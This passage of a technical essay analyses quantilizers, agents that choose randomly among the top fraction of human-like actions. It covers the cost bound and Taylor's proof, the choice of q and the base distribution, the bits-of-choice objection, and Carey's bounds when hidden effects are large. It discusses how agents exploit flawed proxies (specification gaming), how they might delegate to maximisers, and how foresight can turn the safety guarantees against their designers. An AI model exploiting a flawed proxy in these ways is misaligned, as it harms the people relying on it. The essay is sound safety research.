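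The conclusion about copies doesn't quite follow, because a Lyapunov time isn't a prediction horizon. By the formula above, a copy a million times more accurate would stay close for about 14 Lyapunov times longer, which is still only seconds. More importantly, a forecaster can often predict people without simulating their neurons. Someone who has caught the 8:15 train every working day for ten years will probably catch it tomorrow. AI Impacts accepts that some aspects of human behaviour are predictable, either because the relevant parts of the brain aren't behaving chaotically or because the chaos has stable statistics. It also accepts that a forecaster can often predict averages beyond the horizon, such as July being warmer than January.

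Chaos can also be too slow to matter to someone planning for the next century. AI Impacts thinks the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but with a Lyapunov time unlikely to be below 100,000 years.

According to AI Impacts, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a related argument that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term ones, where everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts thinks the argument needs changing because finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself difficult, and the Swedish figures might only show that chief executives also need charisma. It expects extra intelligence to help less where there is chaos, but still to help. This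 seems right, and it means an agent could know considerably more than people do about the long run while knowing very little in absolute terms.

### Steering

A highly capable agent could in principle steer a sensitive system, because small pushes grow into large effects. If a butterfly's flap can move a tornado, an agent that knew the atmosphere well enough could choose the flap that put the tornado where it wanted. But any errors in the agent's knowledge of the atmosphere grow as fast as the effects of its push, which makes steering difficult. In a blog post about popular accounts of chaos, Cook calls the belief that people can engineer butterfly effects the optimistic fallacy. He calls the belief that the world is simply unpredictable the pessimistic fallacy, since some events, such as tomorrow's sunrise, are predictable.

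A nudge steers a chaotic system only if the agent knows the system's state more precisely than the size of the nudge. If displacements in a storm's path double every three days, an agent can shift the storm by 1 km in 60 days' time with a push of 1 mm today. But if the agent is wrong by 1 m about where the storm is today, it will be wrong by about 1,000 km in 60 days. The push will still move the storm 1 km from the path it would otherwise have taken, but the agent won't know what that path was, so it can't tell whether the push will bring the storm nearer to the agent's target or take it further away. Waiting doesn't help, because the push and the error grow at the same rate.

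A real agent would also have to foresee the other disturbances of a millimetre or more throughout the 60 days, from passing lorries as well as butterflies. Some of these disturbances will come from people with their own goals. If they notice events drifting in a direction they dislike, they may correct the drift without knowing what caused it.

Correcting the storm's path repeatedly is much easier than steering it with a single early push. If the agent can measure the storm and move it every three days, the error in the storm's position doubles only once between corrections. To keep the storm within 1 km of a chosen path, the agent must place it to within about 500 m each time, instead of to within 1 mm at the start. However, the agent needs access to the storm for the whole 60 days, and its pushes must be much larger, moving the storm by up to about a kilometre instead of a millimetre. AI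 Impacts makes a similar point about controlling the weather, which it considers partly possible by methods such as seeding clouds, if the controller adjusts them every day.

Much successful long-term planning probably relies on repeated follow-up. A campaigner who wants a new law talks to legislators, finds out who is still unconvinced and goes back to them. She doesn't try to work out which small event will set off the right chain of events. An agent with unremarkable foresight could have large effects over many years in the same way, if it were patient and nobody stopped it. Leaving home a minute late involves no such follow-up, so it is close to useless as a way of bringing about a particular event ten years later.

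### Who can predict which effects

Foresight affects an agent's choices only if the agent expects different actions to have different downstream effects. E_agent(B | a) is the downstream effect that the agent expects from action a, and E_people(B | a) is the effect that people expect. Three cases matter for the safety of a quantilizer, depending on whether each of these expectations varies between actions.

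Some effects are unpredictable for everyone, so neither expectation varies. Whether a late departure leads to a tornado two years later is almost certainly an example. Complete knowledge of the atmosphere and of everything that will disturb it might make the tornado predictable, but the horizon formula shows that trying to get there by gradually improving incomplete knowledge is hopeless.

Both people and the agent can predict other effects. A broker knows that selling a very large holding in one afternoon may start a panic, and GiveWell was able to check whether bednets disrupted local markets. People can warn the agent about a harm they foresee. They also tend to avoid causing it, so fewer ordinary actions lead to it.

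The agent can predict the remaining effects but people can't, so E_agent(B | a) varies while E_people(B | a) stays the same. People are then in Alice's position at the fork when somebody else has the map. Chaos makes such effects unlikely where the outcome depends on the exact timing of small events, but they could arise elsewhere. An agent with a much better weather model might predict that a shipment will meet a storm in three weeks, when human forecasters can only give the seasonal average. An agent might also make progress on questions that are hard without being chaotic, such as Greaves's question about bednets and population. By analysing the records of thousands of districts, it might find out which of the rival arguments are stronger. If it then explained its findings and people believed them, they could predict the effect too.

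The agent's foresight can matter even when it is far from certain. According to Palmer, weather forecasters typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and estimate a probability from the results. Relief agencies then send food and medicine once the probability of a disaster passes a threshold.

When the stakes are large, even a very slight advantage in prediction can substantially change an action's expected effect. Suppose that an action will eventually either gain or lose £1 billion, and that people think the two are equally likely, so they calculate its expected downstream effect as zero. If the agent has evidence that raises the probability of the gain to 50.1%, the expected effect is 0.501 × £1 billion − 0.499 × £1 billion, or £2 million, as much as the best ordinary plan earned in the earlier trading example. If the evidence favours the loss by the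 same margin, the expected effect is a loss of £2 million. The agent would still be wrong about the direction 49.9% of the time, and an observer would need to record about a million independent choices of this kind to distinguish its foresight from luck.

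## How a quantilizer works and what it guarantees

How a quantilizer would use such foresight depends on how far it can shift probability from one ordinary action to another. Its definition sets an exact limit on that shift, and the safety guarantee follows from this limit.

### The procedure

The designers choose a base distribution, D, which gives each available action a probability D(a). The agent calculates each action's expected proxy utility, U(a), and ranks the actions from best to worst. It goes down the list, adding up the base probabilities until the total reaches q. It discards everything below that point and draws one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

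The "top 10%" therefore means the top 10% of the probability, not the top 10% of the actions. A thousand plans that brokers almost never think of may together have less probability than one plan that brokers use every week.

Suppose that a broker has four possible plans, and that the agent is a quantilizer with q = 0.2.

| Plan | Base probability | Expected profit (£ million) | Probability under the quantilizer |
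|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated options trade | 2% | 5 | 10% |
| Bet on a merger | 8% | 2 | 40% |
| Switch between funds | 30% | 1.5 | 50% |
| Leave the money where it is | 60% | 0.5 | 0% |

The first two plans account for 10% of the base probability. The agent needs another 10% to reach 20%, so it takes a third of the third plan's 30%. It then divides each of these probabilities by 0.2 so that they add up to one. The broker earns £1.01 million on average and the quantilizer £2.05 million. A maximiser would make the options trade every time and expect £5 million.

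Definitions differ slightly in how they handle actions that tie at the cut-off. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, puts tied actions in an arbitrary order, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shares the remaining probability among them in proportion to the base distribution. The choice doesn't affect the expected proxy utility or the guarantee.

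As q approaches zero, the quantilizer behaves increasingly like a maximiser. In the table, it makes the options trade every time when q is 0.02 or less. However small q is, it never takes an action to which the base distribution gives zero probability.

### The limit on cost

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. An action above the cut-off has a probability of exactly D(a)/q. An action at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than D(a)/q, and an action below it gets nothing. So for every action,

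Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

With q = 0.2, the quantilizer is at most five times as likely as the broker to choose any given plan. The first two plans in the table reach this limit.

Now let c(a) be the cost of each action, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a),

or at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. MIRI gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, which costs at most 10 times as much as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer, which costs at most 100 times as much. The proof doesn't use any information about which actions are costly. It does need every cost to be zero or more, since multiplying a negative cost by a larger probability would make the sum smaller.

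The bound also equals the expected total cost of 1/q ordinary actions, so anyone who would worry about letting human brokers carry out 100 plans should worry about letting a 0.01-quantilizer carry out one.

In the earlier stock-market example, a human broker sets off the £1 billion crash once in 100,000 plans, for an expected cost of £10,000. Because the crash also earns the most profit, it is at the top of the ranking. A 0.01-quantilizer will therefore choose it once in 1,000 plans, which raises the expected cost 100 times, to £1 million. Ordinary plans earn up to £2 million, so the agent might still be worth using. With q = 0.001, the expected cost is £10 million, and the agent is clearly not worth using.

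The same limit applies to handing the task over to a maximiser, as a satisficer might do. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. If a person would delegate to a maximiser in one of every ten million plans, a 0.01-quantilizer will do so in at most one of every 100,000. This bound is only as reliable as the one-in-ten-million estimate, which may be hard to make once programs that can do most of a broker's job are easy to buy.

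### Why no other rule does better

Many rules can keep expected cost within 1/q times the base distribution's, including one that just copies the base distribution. Taylor proved that, among all rules that meet this bound for every possible cost function, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility.

Her proof is short. Suppose that an agent picks actions according to some distribution P, and that its expected cost is never more than 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever the cost function turns out to be. Then P must obey the same limit as the quantilizer, P(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If it didn't, there would be some action a\* with P(a\*) > D(a\*)/q. Consider a cost function under which a\* costs 1/D(a\*) and every other action is free. The base distribution's expected cost is D(a\*) × 1/D(a\*) = 1. The agent's expected cost is P(a\*)/D(a\*), which is more than 1/q, and this contradicts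 the assumption. (If D(a\*) is zero, let a\* cost 1 instead. The base distribution then has no expected cost and the agent has some, so the agent breaks the limit again.)

The quantilizer is the distribution with the highest expected proxy utility when no action can have a probability above D(a)/q. It is built by giving the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then doing the same for the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This happens when the actions used so far have a total base probability of q.

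The proof also shows why the agent has to choose at random. Suppose it instead always took one good but not extreme action, such as the one ranked at the 90th percentile. If people take that action once in a million times, the agent has made it a million times as likely, and nobody has checked whether it is one of the costly ones. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey makes the same objection to agents that maximise a mixture of proxy utility and resemblance to human behaviour, because they also tend to settle on one fixed action. Where actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss has no limit.

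In 2023, LessWrong user Alex Altair asked why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution, since the highest-ranked actions seem the most likely to exploit a flaw in the proxy. Taylor's proof doesn't assume this, because it covers every cost function equally, including those that put all the cost just below the top. Designers with reason to believe that the proxy becomes much less accurate near the top could do better by discarding the top as well. If they knew exactly how the proxy's errors were distributed, they could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there instead of choosing at random. But this calculation can be sensitive to small mistakes about the error distribution, and designers who are considering a quantilizer because they know little about the errors are unlikely to know that distribution well.

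The quantilizer is therefore the best rule for a designer who wants protection against the worst case and knows nothing about costs except that they are low on average. This is extremely cautious, because it guards even against a cost function that assigns a high cost to one peculiar action among millions. Such a function is possible, but it may not resemble anything people care about. A less cautious designer could seek protection only against cost functions simple enough for a computer to learn, and train the agent against a second system that searches for the most damaging of them. That agent might achieve more than a quantilizer, but its guarantee would be weaker.

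### Guaranteed value

Designers can't tell from a limit on cost whether the agent is worth switching on. In January 2016, Taylor gave a second interpretation of quantilizers that helps them judge this. She treated the proxy utility U as an estimate of the true utility V, and assumed that the estimate's average absolute error over the base distribution is at most k. The designers don't know V, so they want the highest value they can guarantee for every V consistent with this assumption.

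The worst possibility is one in which U never understates V. Any understatement would use up part of the permitted error while making the agent's actions better than they look. So the designers can write V(a) = U(a) − c(a), where c is never negative and averages at most k over the base distribution. By the limit on cost, the quantilizer's expected value of c is at most k/q, and therefore

expected V ≥ expected U − k/q,

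where both expectations are over the quantilizer's choices. This is the sense in which a quantilizer has a guarantee. Because the quantilizer has the most expected U for any given limit on cost, no other rule has a higher guaranteed value than a quantilizer with the best q.

Taylor also gave the agent the option of doing nothing, which she valued at zero. The agent should then act only if expected U − k/q is positive for some q.

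To see how the two terms trade off, suppose that the proxy utility of ordinary plans is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then runs from 1 − q to 1, and its average is 1 − q/2. Suppose also that one plan in 10,000 has a hidden cost of 1,000 and the rest have none, so that k = 0.1. The guaranteed value is

1 − q/2 − 0.1/q.

Copying the base distribution (q = 1) guarantees 0.40. Taking the top half guarantees 1 − 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.55. Taking the top tenth guarantees 1 − 0.05 − 1 = −0.05, so it would be safer to do nothing. Moving from the top half to the top tenth raises the agent's average proxy utility from 0.75 to 0.95, but it also raises the possible cost from 0.2 to 1.

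The best q comes from setting the derivative, −1/2 + k/q², to zero. This gives q = √(2k), or about 0.45 when k = 0.1, and a guaranteed value of 1 − √(2k), or about 0.55. For other values of k:

| Average hidden cost of an ordinary plan (k) | Best q | Guaranteed value at that q | Guaranteed value of copying people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
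| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.495 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49995 |

When k is 0.5 or more, an ordinary plan's average hidden cost is at least as large as its average visible benefit. The formula would put the best q at 1 or above, but q can't exceed 1, so the best the agent can do is copy people. That guarantees 0.5 − k, which is at most zero, so nothing the agent does has a guaranteed value above zero.

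When k is below 0.5, some quantilizer always beats copying people, but only slightly when k is near 0.5. The best q falls more slowly than the costs do. Moving from the top tenth to the top hundredth makes sense only if the average hidden cost is 100 times lower.

These figures are worst cases. The −0.05 for the top tenth assumes that all the costly plans are in the top tenth. If they were spread evenly through the ranking, the expected cost would stay at 0.1 for every q, and the top tenth would have an expected true value of 0.85. But people use a quantilizer because they suspect that plans which exploit a flaw in the proxy will score well on it, and if they do, the worst-case figure is the accurate one.

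### Choosing q

The calculation for evenly spread utilities follows a more general rule. As q rises, the agent includes worse plans, which lowers its expected proxy utility but also makes the costly plans less likely. The guaranteed value rises as long as the proxy utility of the next plan down the list exceeds it, and is highest where the two are equal. When k = 0.1 and q is 0.45, the plan at the cut-off has a proxy utility of 0.55, the same as the guaranteed value.

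In *When to use quantilization*, Carey considers when either extreme is the right choice. If all ordinary actions have the same proxy utility, the agent gains nothing by selecting among them and should copy the base distribution. If k is zero, no action that people ever take has a hidden cost, and the agent can safely maximise among those actions. But if k is above zero, k/q grows without limit as q shrinks. Maximising could then be best only if the proxy utility of the top fraction grew at least as fast, which Carey points out would require a base distribution with infinite expected utility. The case for an intermediate q depends on some fairly common actions being much better than average.

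Designers can't find the best q without knowing k, and k is the average of a cost they have not written down. They might estimate it from a record of what people have done. But if one plan in 10,000 is costly, a record of 1,000 plans will probably contain no costly ones. To be 95% confident that costly plans are no more common than that, the designers would need about 30,000 plans in a row without one, and they would have to recognise the cost when they saw it. Harms that appear only decades later would be missing from the record however many plans it contained.

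Mistakes about k matter more when q is small, because the agent can multiply the unexpected cost by up to 1/q. Suppose the designers believe k is 0.1 and set q to 0.45, but k is really 0.4. The guaranteed value is about −0.12, while copying people would have guaranteed 0.10. Designers who are unsure of k should therefore choose a higher q than their best estimate of k suggests.

*Whether or Where?* (2026), a study of selection by proxy scores, defines a curve that gives the average true utility of the options at each quantile of the proxy score. A quantilizer's expected true utility is the average height of this curve over the top fraction q. If the curve rises for most of its length and drops sharply at the end, setting q too high includes so many mediocre actions that the agent is hardly better than a person, while setting it too low leaves only actions that exploit the proxy. If the only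 way to score well on the proxy is to do something harmful, no choice of q will help, and the designers need a better proxy.

Another design keeps every action whose proxy utility is within, say, 10% of the highest available. This avoids mediocre actions but no longer limits cost, because the actions that qualify may have almost no base probability. In the stock-market example, the crash earns £50 million and the best ordinary plan earns £2 million, so the crash is the only plan within 10% of the top. The design is more sensible where the designers can cap the proxy utility and arrange for a safe plan to reach the cap. If they want one paperclip, they might leave wire and a simple bending tool within the agent's reach. The agent should then have many slightly different ways to make a paperclip safely, and these may make up most of the actions near the top of the ranking. This depends on the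 designers being right that a safe plan exists, which is fairly easy to check for a paperclip and much harder for a new medicine.

### Choosing the base distribution

The base distribution affects both terms of the guarantee, because it determines k and how small q must be before the agent does anything useful.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* analyses a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution, which makes every possible action equally likely. This distribution is simple to define but a poor choice for most real tasks. Almost every random sequence of motor commands will leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor. If one sequence in a trillion makes coffee, q has to be about one in a trillion for the robot to make coffee reliably, and the limit on cost is then a trillion times the cost of twitching. Some other sequences will set fire to the kitchen,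 and nothing in the procedure makes those less likely than the ones that make coffee safely.

The designers can instead use a distribution of attempts by people steering the robot by remote control. If half of these attempts produce coffee and the proxy utility ranks them above the failures, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 will succeed every time, and its expected hidden cost will be at most four times that of a person at the controls. MIRI describes a quantilizer based on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The proxy utility favours good results, possibly achieved by new methods, and the base distribution keeps the quantilizer close to predictable behaviour.

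The obvious way to obtain such a distribution is to train a model to predict what a person would do, but a very good model might predict a single action with near certainty. Suppose it gives one action a probability of 99.9%, and all the actions that share the remaining 0.1% are better. A 0.01-quantilizer can make these at most 100 times as likely, so it will still choose the predicted action at least 90% of the time. To get much improvement, the designers would have to set q near 0.001 or below, where the limit on cost is weak. A worse model would spread its predictions more widely, but the spread would reflect the model's faults as much as the variety of human behaviour.

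People often fail to take an action only because they didn't think of it, so one possible solution is for the designers to vary the circumstances slightly and collect the model's predictions across all the variations. They might change the order of the options on a list, make the room a little warmer, or suppose that the person had just been thinking of some random word. This seems reasonable for most decisions, but it can backfire when the change affects which options are sensible, as a warmer room does for somebody deciding whether to wear a jacket. The person could also deliberately choose at random to give the quantilizer a wider range of actions, but it isn't clear how anyone would do this well for a complicated plan.

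Designers could avoid modelling people by giving each action a weight that falls as its measured side effects rise. The guarantee would then depend on how well they measured side effects, a problem quantilization was supposed to make less urgent.

Language models already approximate a distribution over human behaviour, at least in writing. Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, pointed out that models such as GPT-3 can be thought of as quantilizers because they generate human-like text. Prompting such a model in effect selects, from everything people might write, the texts that begin with that prompt. If people would write the prompt with probability p, no text that follows it becomes more than 1/p times as likely as before, so p plays the role of q. Carey concludes that the guarantee is very weak, because p is tiny for any prompt of ordinary length. If people would write a prompt once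 in 10^20 documents, the expected cost could rise by a factor of up to 10^20.

### The bits-of-choice objection

In 2021 the LessWrong user itaibn0 argued that a quantilizer is equivalent to an ordinary maximiser that can send only a message of about log₂(1/q) bits. This is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q = one in a million.

Half of the argument is fairly easy to verify. If the designers generate a long list of random draws from the base distribution in advance, the chance that none of the first 5/q draws falls in the top fraction q is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. A maximiser that can only name a position on this list can therefore almost always find an action at or above the quantilizer's cut-off. For q = 0.01, it needs to choose among 500 positions, which takes about 9 bits, compared with log₂(1/q) ≈ 6.6 bits.

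The other half concerns a maximiser that can use any plan it can describe in n bits. Suppose the base distribution gives each of these plans a probability of at least about 1/2ⁿ, as it might if it consisted of random bit strings run as programs. A quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ must then choose something at least as good as the best of these plans. Itaibn0 adds that MIRI researchers had already considered making an AI safe by restricting its inputs and outputs, and had generally judged this unsatisfactory. If quantilization is the same approach in another form, it should be unsatisfactory too.

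The second half depends heavily on the base distribution. Some very harmful plans have short descriptions, such as running a dangerous program that already exists on a nearby computer. Such plans would be fairly common among random programs but might be extremely rare among the things an office worker does in a day. A maximiser that can send any 6-bit message might use one to start the program, whereas a quantilizer based on the office worker's actions can use its 6.6 bits only to choose among about 100 things the worker might have done.

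The two agents are also equivalent only in how well they score on the proxy, so the quantilizer's limit on cost need not apply to the maximiser. A maximiser with a fixed list always picks the best-scoring plan on it, so once the list exists, the choice is no longer random and the limit does not hold. A similar limit does hold if the maximiser gets a fresh list for each decision. A program that searches very hard for the best short message might also affect the world through the search itself, for instance by using memory in a pattern that corrupts other data on the same computer, and counting the bits in its final answer would not reveal this.

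The objection gives a good measure of how little quantilizers can improve on the behaviour they start from, but it doesn't show that they are unsafe. Halving q gives the agent one more bit of choice and doubles the limit on cost. In the example with k = 0.1, the best quantilizer has only about 1.2 bits. If only one ordinary attempt in a million would succeed at a task, the task needs about 20 bits. A quantilizer can then guarantee a positive result only if the average hidden cost of an ordinary attempt is less than about a millionth of the value of success.

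## What large good and bad effects do to the guarantee

If half of all car trips eventually do great harm, ordinary actions have an enormous average hidden cost, and a guarantee that subtracts k/q from the agent's expected proxy utility is worthless for any agent that draws on human behaviour. But the other half of the trips may do just as much good. In that case, people who drive to work don't make the world worse on average, and neither would an agent that copied them exactly. The problem arises when an agent selects some of their actions and discards the rest.

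### Taylor's question

In 2015, Taylor suggested that most ordinary actions might be either very good or very bad, and that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) might be able to predict which. Drawing from the base distribution would then have a high expected cost, but an equally high expected benefit would cancel it. A quantilizer might keep most of the cost and lose the benefit. Her questions for future research included how much of a problem this is in practice and how designers could reduce it.

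She said only that this may happen, and the definition of a quantilizer allows it but doesn't imply it. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, which limits how much the expected harm can grow. There is no similar limit on how much of the benefit can be lost. With q = 0.1, the agent discards 90% of the base probability, and if the large benefits all come from actions in that 90%, it loses them all.

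*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains a single rotten one. In the situation Taylor describes, half the heap is rotten and the other half is unusually good. Someone who picks at random still breaks even, but someone who picks only from the largest tenth could do much better or much worse, depending on whether large apples are more often rotten.

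### Whose knowledge defines cost

One definition of cost that Taylor suggested is

c(a) = max{0, E[V | do nothing] − E[V | a]}.

The formula averages over an action's possible outcomes before discarding any gain. Suppose an action has an equal chance of gaining or losing £1 billion. Its expected effect is zero, so its cost is zero. If the formula discarded the gain before averaging, the cost would be £500 million.

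An expectation depends on what somebody knows, and the formula doesn't specify whose knowledge to use. The agent that could predict the direction of such a £1 billion effect correctly 50.1% of the time expects half of the actions to gain £2 million and the other half to lose £2 million. Given what the agent knows, the average cost of an ordinary action is therefore £1 million. Given what people know, it is zero, because they expect no net gain or loss from any of the actions. For someone who knew every outcome in advance, it would be £500 million.

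The measured cost of ordinary life rises as forecasts improve, even if people keep doing the same things with the same results. Effects that nobody can foresee, such as a tornado two years after a late departure, average out and add nothing to the cost. Once the agent can foresee the effects, the harms count in full and the benefits don't offset them.

The agent's foresight is not harmful in itself, however. Suppose that Alice, at her fork in the road, has a companion who knows the way but tosses a coin to decide which road to recommend. His advice is no worse than her own guess. The designers of an agent are in a similar position if its choices don't depend on what it knows about the distant future. They should worry when its choices do depend on that knowledge, or when the proxy happens to favour actions with bad distant effects that nobody has noticed. The risk in both cases comes from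 the correlation between an action's rank and its downstream effect.

### A worked example

Let V = U + B, where U is the proxy utility and B is the downstream effect. Suppose that across the base distribution, U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and B is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, so about two-thirds of ordinary actions have downstream effects between −100 and 100. Doing nothing has a value of 0. The agent can foresee B exactly, but people can't foresee it at all.

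Copying people is worth 0.5 on average, because B averages zero. But the harmful half of B, taken alone, gives an expected cost of

E[max(0, −B)] = 100/√(2π) ≈ 39.9.

With this value of k, a quantilizer's guaranteed value is 1 − q/2 − 39.9/q. This is highest at q = 1, where the agent only copies people, and even there it is about −39.4. Designers who relied on this figure would never switch the agent on, and by the same reasoning they would have to stop people from going to work.

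A quantilizer's actual result depends on the correlation, ρ, between B and the ranking. The calculation of ρ converts the ranks to a bell curve as well and assumes that B and the converted ranks are jointly normal. The top tenth of a bell curve averages about 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so with q = 0.1, the average downstream effect of the chosen action is 1.755 × 100 × ρ, or 175.5ρ.

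| Correlation between ranking and B | Average downstream effect | Expected true utility with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +17.5 | 18.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| −0.0026 | −0.45 | 0.50 |
| −0.1 | −17.5 | −16.6 |
| −1 | −175.5 | −174.5 |

When the ranking is unrelated to B, the quantilizer keeps all of the cost and benefit, and it gains 0.45 over copying people. A correlation of −0.1 between the ranking and B, which would count as weak in most research, makes it lose about 17.5, nearly 40 times that gain. A correlation of only −0.0026 cancels the gain.

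Designers have little hope of ruling out such a small correlation by observation. To distinguish it from chance with reasonable confidence, they would need records of about 600,000 independent actions, each with its distant effects fully known. Changing q doesn't help much, since the correlation that cancels the gain is −0.0031 at q = 0.5 and −0.0019 at q = 0.01.

The size of the foreseeable effects matters much more. If B had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 100, only a correlation of −0.26 would cancel the gain at q = 0.1. If the ranking is related to B only through the agent's forecasts, it can't correlate with B more strongly than the forecasts do. An agent that predicts the direction of an all-or-nothing effect correctly 50.1% of the time has forecasts that correlate with B at 0.002. Even this very slight foresight is close to enough to cancel the gain when the standard deviation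 is 100.

The table also shows that the one-sided guarantee overstates the worst possible loss. For q = 0.1 it gives a limit of 399, because it allows for all the harm coming from the top tenth of actions. In this example half of all actions are harmful, and they can't all fit into a tenth of the distribution, so the worst possible loss is 175.5. A bound that used the variance of B could take account of this.

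### What could produce a correlation

Chance produces some correlation in any finite set of actions. If the top tenth contains 1,000 equally likely plans, their average downstream effect is typically about 3 above or below zero. That is several times the gain from quantilizing, but it is as likely to be a benefit as a harm, so it doesn't change the expected result.

The most worrying source of a systematic correlation is an agent that counts foreseen distant effects when it calculates U. Suppose designers ask a trading agent for profit and don't set a deadline. The agent predicts that one plan will bankrupt a rival in five years, and that another will lead to more lenient regulation in twenty. It adds the resulting profits to each plan's score. If these distant profits have a standard deviation of £100 million across plans, while the immediate profits differ by at most £1 million, the immediate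 profits will hardly affect the ranking. The designers wanted something slightly better than an ordinary broker, but their agent selects plans almost entirely for their distant effects.

Each plan in the top tenth would then bring the firm about £175 million in distant profit. If each pound of that profit costs other people £2, the overall effect is a loss of about £175 million. If the profit comes from useful products, and each pound of it brings a pound of benefit to others, the overall effect is a gain of about £350 million. An agent whose proxy accurately included distant effects would benefit from foresight and do very well, but designers who could write such a proxy wouldn't need a quantilizer.

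The obvious precaution is to count only profits up to the end of the year. The agent's foresight about later decades then doesn't directly affect the ranking, but the ranking may still correlate with later effects. Asbestos was cheap and protected well against fire, so building plans that used it would have ranked high on cost and fire resistance long before most builders knew that it caused cancer. Other profitable plans have lasting good effects, such as a railway that people use for a century. Nobody knows how these good and bad effects balance across everything people do, and there is no particular reason to expect them to cancel to within a fraction of one per cent.

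People's choices may also make benefits correlate with harms. A broker who picks a low-profit plan probably has some other reason for it, such as protecting a client's savings, whereas a high profit may persuade her to accept a plan with drawbacks. Among the plans brokers choose, the more profitable ones will then tend to be worse in other respects, even if profit is unrelated to those respects among all possible plans. A quantilizer that ranks the chosen plans by profit will favour the ones with drawbacks. This applies only to effects that people at least dimly foresee, so it wouldn't make profit correlate with a tornado.

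*Embedded Agency* criticises quantilization because lowering q seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Distant effects make this worse, because designers who lower q from 1 to 0.1 see the average proxy utility rise from 0.5 to 0.95, but any loss in B may not appear for decades.

### Carey's bounds

Carey treats the problem more generally by writing true utility as V(a) = U(a) + I(a), where the hidden reward I(a) is everything the proxy leaves out, good or bad. He assumes that the hidden reward averages at least −k over the base distribution. Hidden benefits offset hidden harms in k, so in the example above it is 0 instead of 39.9. Copying people then has a guaranteed value of 0.5, which is correct. The value an agent can guarantee by doing anything else depends on how good or bad the hidden reward of a single action can be.

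Suppose that no action has a hidden reward above c. An action falls short of this ceiling by c − I(a), which is never negative, so a quantilizer can multiply the average shortfall by at most 1/q. The average shortfall under the base distribution is at most c + k. The quantilizer's average hidden reward is therefore at least c − (c + k)/q, which is a loss of at most

(k + (1 − q)c)/q.

When c is zero, this is Taylor's k/q. If k and q are both 0.1, the possible loss is 1 when c is zero, 10 when c is 1, and 901 when c is 100.

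The loss of 901 occurs when every action in the bottom 90% has a hidden reward of 100 and the actions in the top 10% have hidden rewards averaging −901. The base distribution's average hidden reward is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 901 = −0.1, so people who behave this way are doing only slightly worse than they appear to. The quantilizer takes actions only from the top 10%, so it causes the harm without the benefit that nearly cancels it. This is an extreme version of Taylor's worry.

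Hidden benefits don't have to be anywhere near 100 to remove the case for quantilizing. If the proxy utility is again spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k is 0.1, the formula gives these guarantees:

| Largest possible hidden reward (c) | Best q | Guaranteed value at that q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 or more | 1 | 0.40 |

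Once an action's hidden benefit can reach 0.4, which is less than the average visible benefit of an ordinary plan, no method gives the designers a better guarantee than copying people.

Carey then considers a hidden reward that can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −c. A maximiser can lose at most c, so it guarantees the highest available proxy utility minus c. Copying people guarantees their average proxy utility minus k. In the example with evenly spread utilities, these guarantees are 1 − c and 0.5 − k, so maximising is better if c is less than 0.5 + k. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 0.95 − c, because it has a lower proxy utility than the maximiser and may still lose the full c. It may lose that much because all the offsetting benefits may come from actions it has discarded. Carey's theorem is too strong as worded, since it would also rule out the guarantees he has just established.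 His proof does show that no strategy has a better guarantee than the better of maximising and copying people.

If the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only copying people has any guarantee. Any other agent takes some action more often than people do and another less often. The first action could be harmful and the second beneficial, in amounts that cancel exactly at the rates at which people take them. The agent would then make a net loss, which has no limit because both effects can grow in proportion.

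The broker with four plans makes the options trade 2% of the time and leaves the money where it is 60% of the time. Suppose that the options trade has a hidden cost of £5 billion and that leaving the money alone has a hidden benefit of £167 million. On average, the broker's hidden costs and benefits are then about £100 million each, so they cancel. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 makes the options trade 10% of the time and never leaves the money alone, so it has an expected hidden loss of £500 million. If both effects are a thousand times larger, the quantilizer's expected loss rises to £500 billion, while the broker's expected loss is still about zero.

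The same argument applies to an agent that tries to copy the broker but makes the options trade 2.1% of the time. In practice, an agent learns to imitate people from a limited number of examples and will never get all the frequencies exactly right, so a trained imitator has no guarantee against unlimited hidden rewards either. The advantage of imitation over quantilization is therefore less clear-cut than the theorem suggests, although hidden effects would have to be much larger for a nearly accurate imitator to do the same damage.

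An agent can still do well without a guarantee. The bell curve in the worked example has no upper or lower limit, so by Carey's theorem a quantilizer has no guarantee there. With zero correlation, it still beats copying people. The theorems are about hidden rewards arranged in the worst possible way for the particular agent. An agent that uses its foresight to pick actions could come much closer to that worst case than one whose ranking has nothing to do with the distant future.

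### Which tasks are suitable

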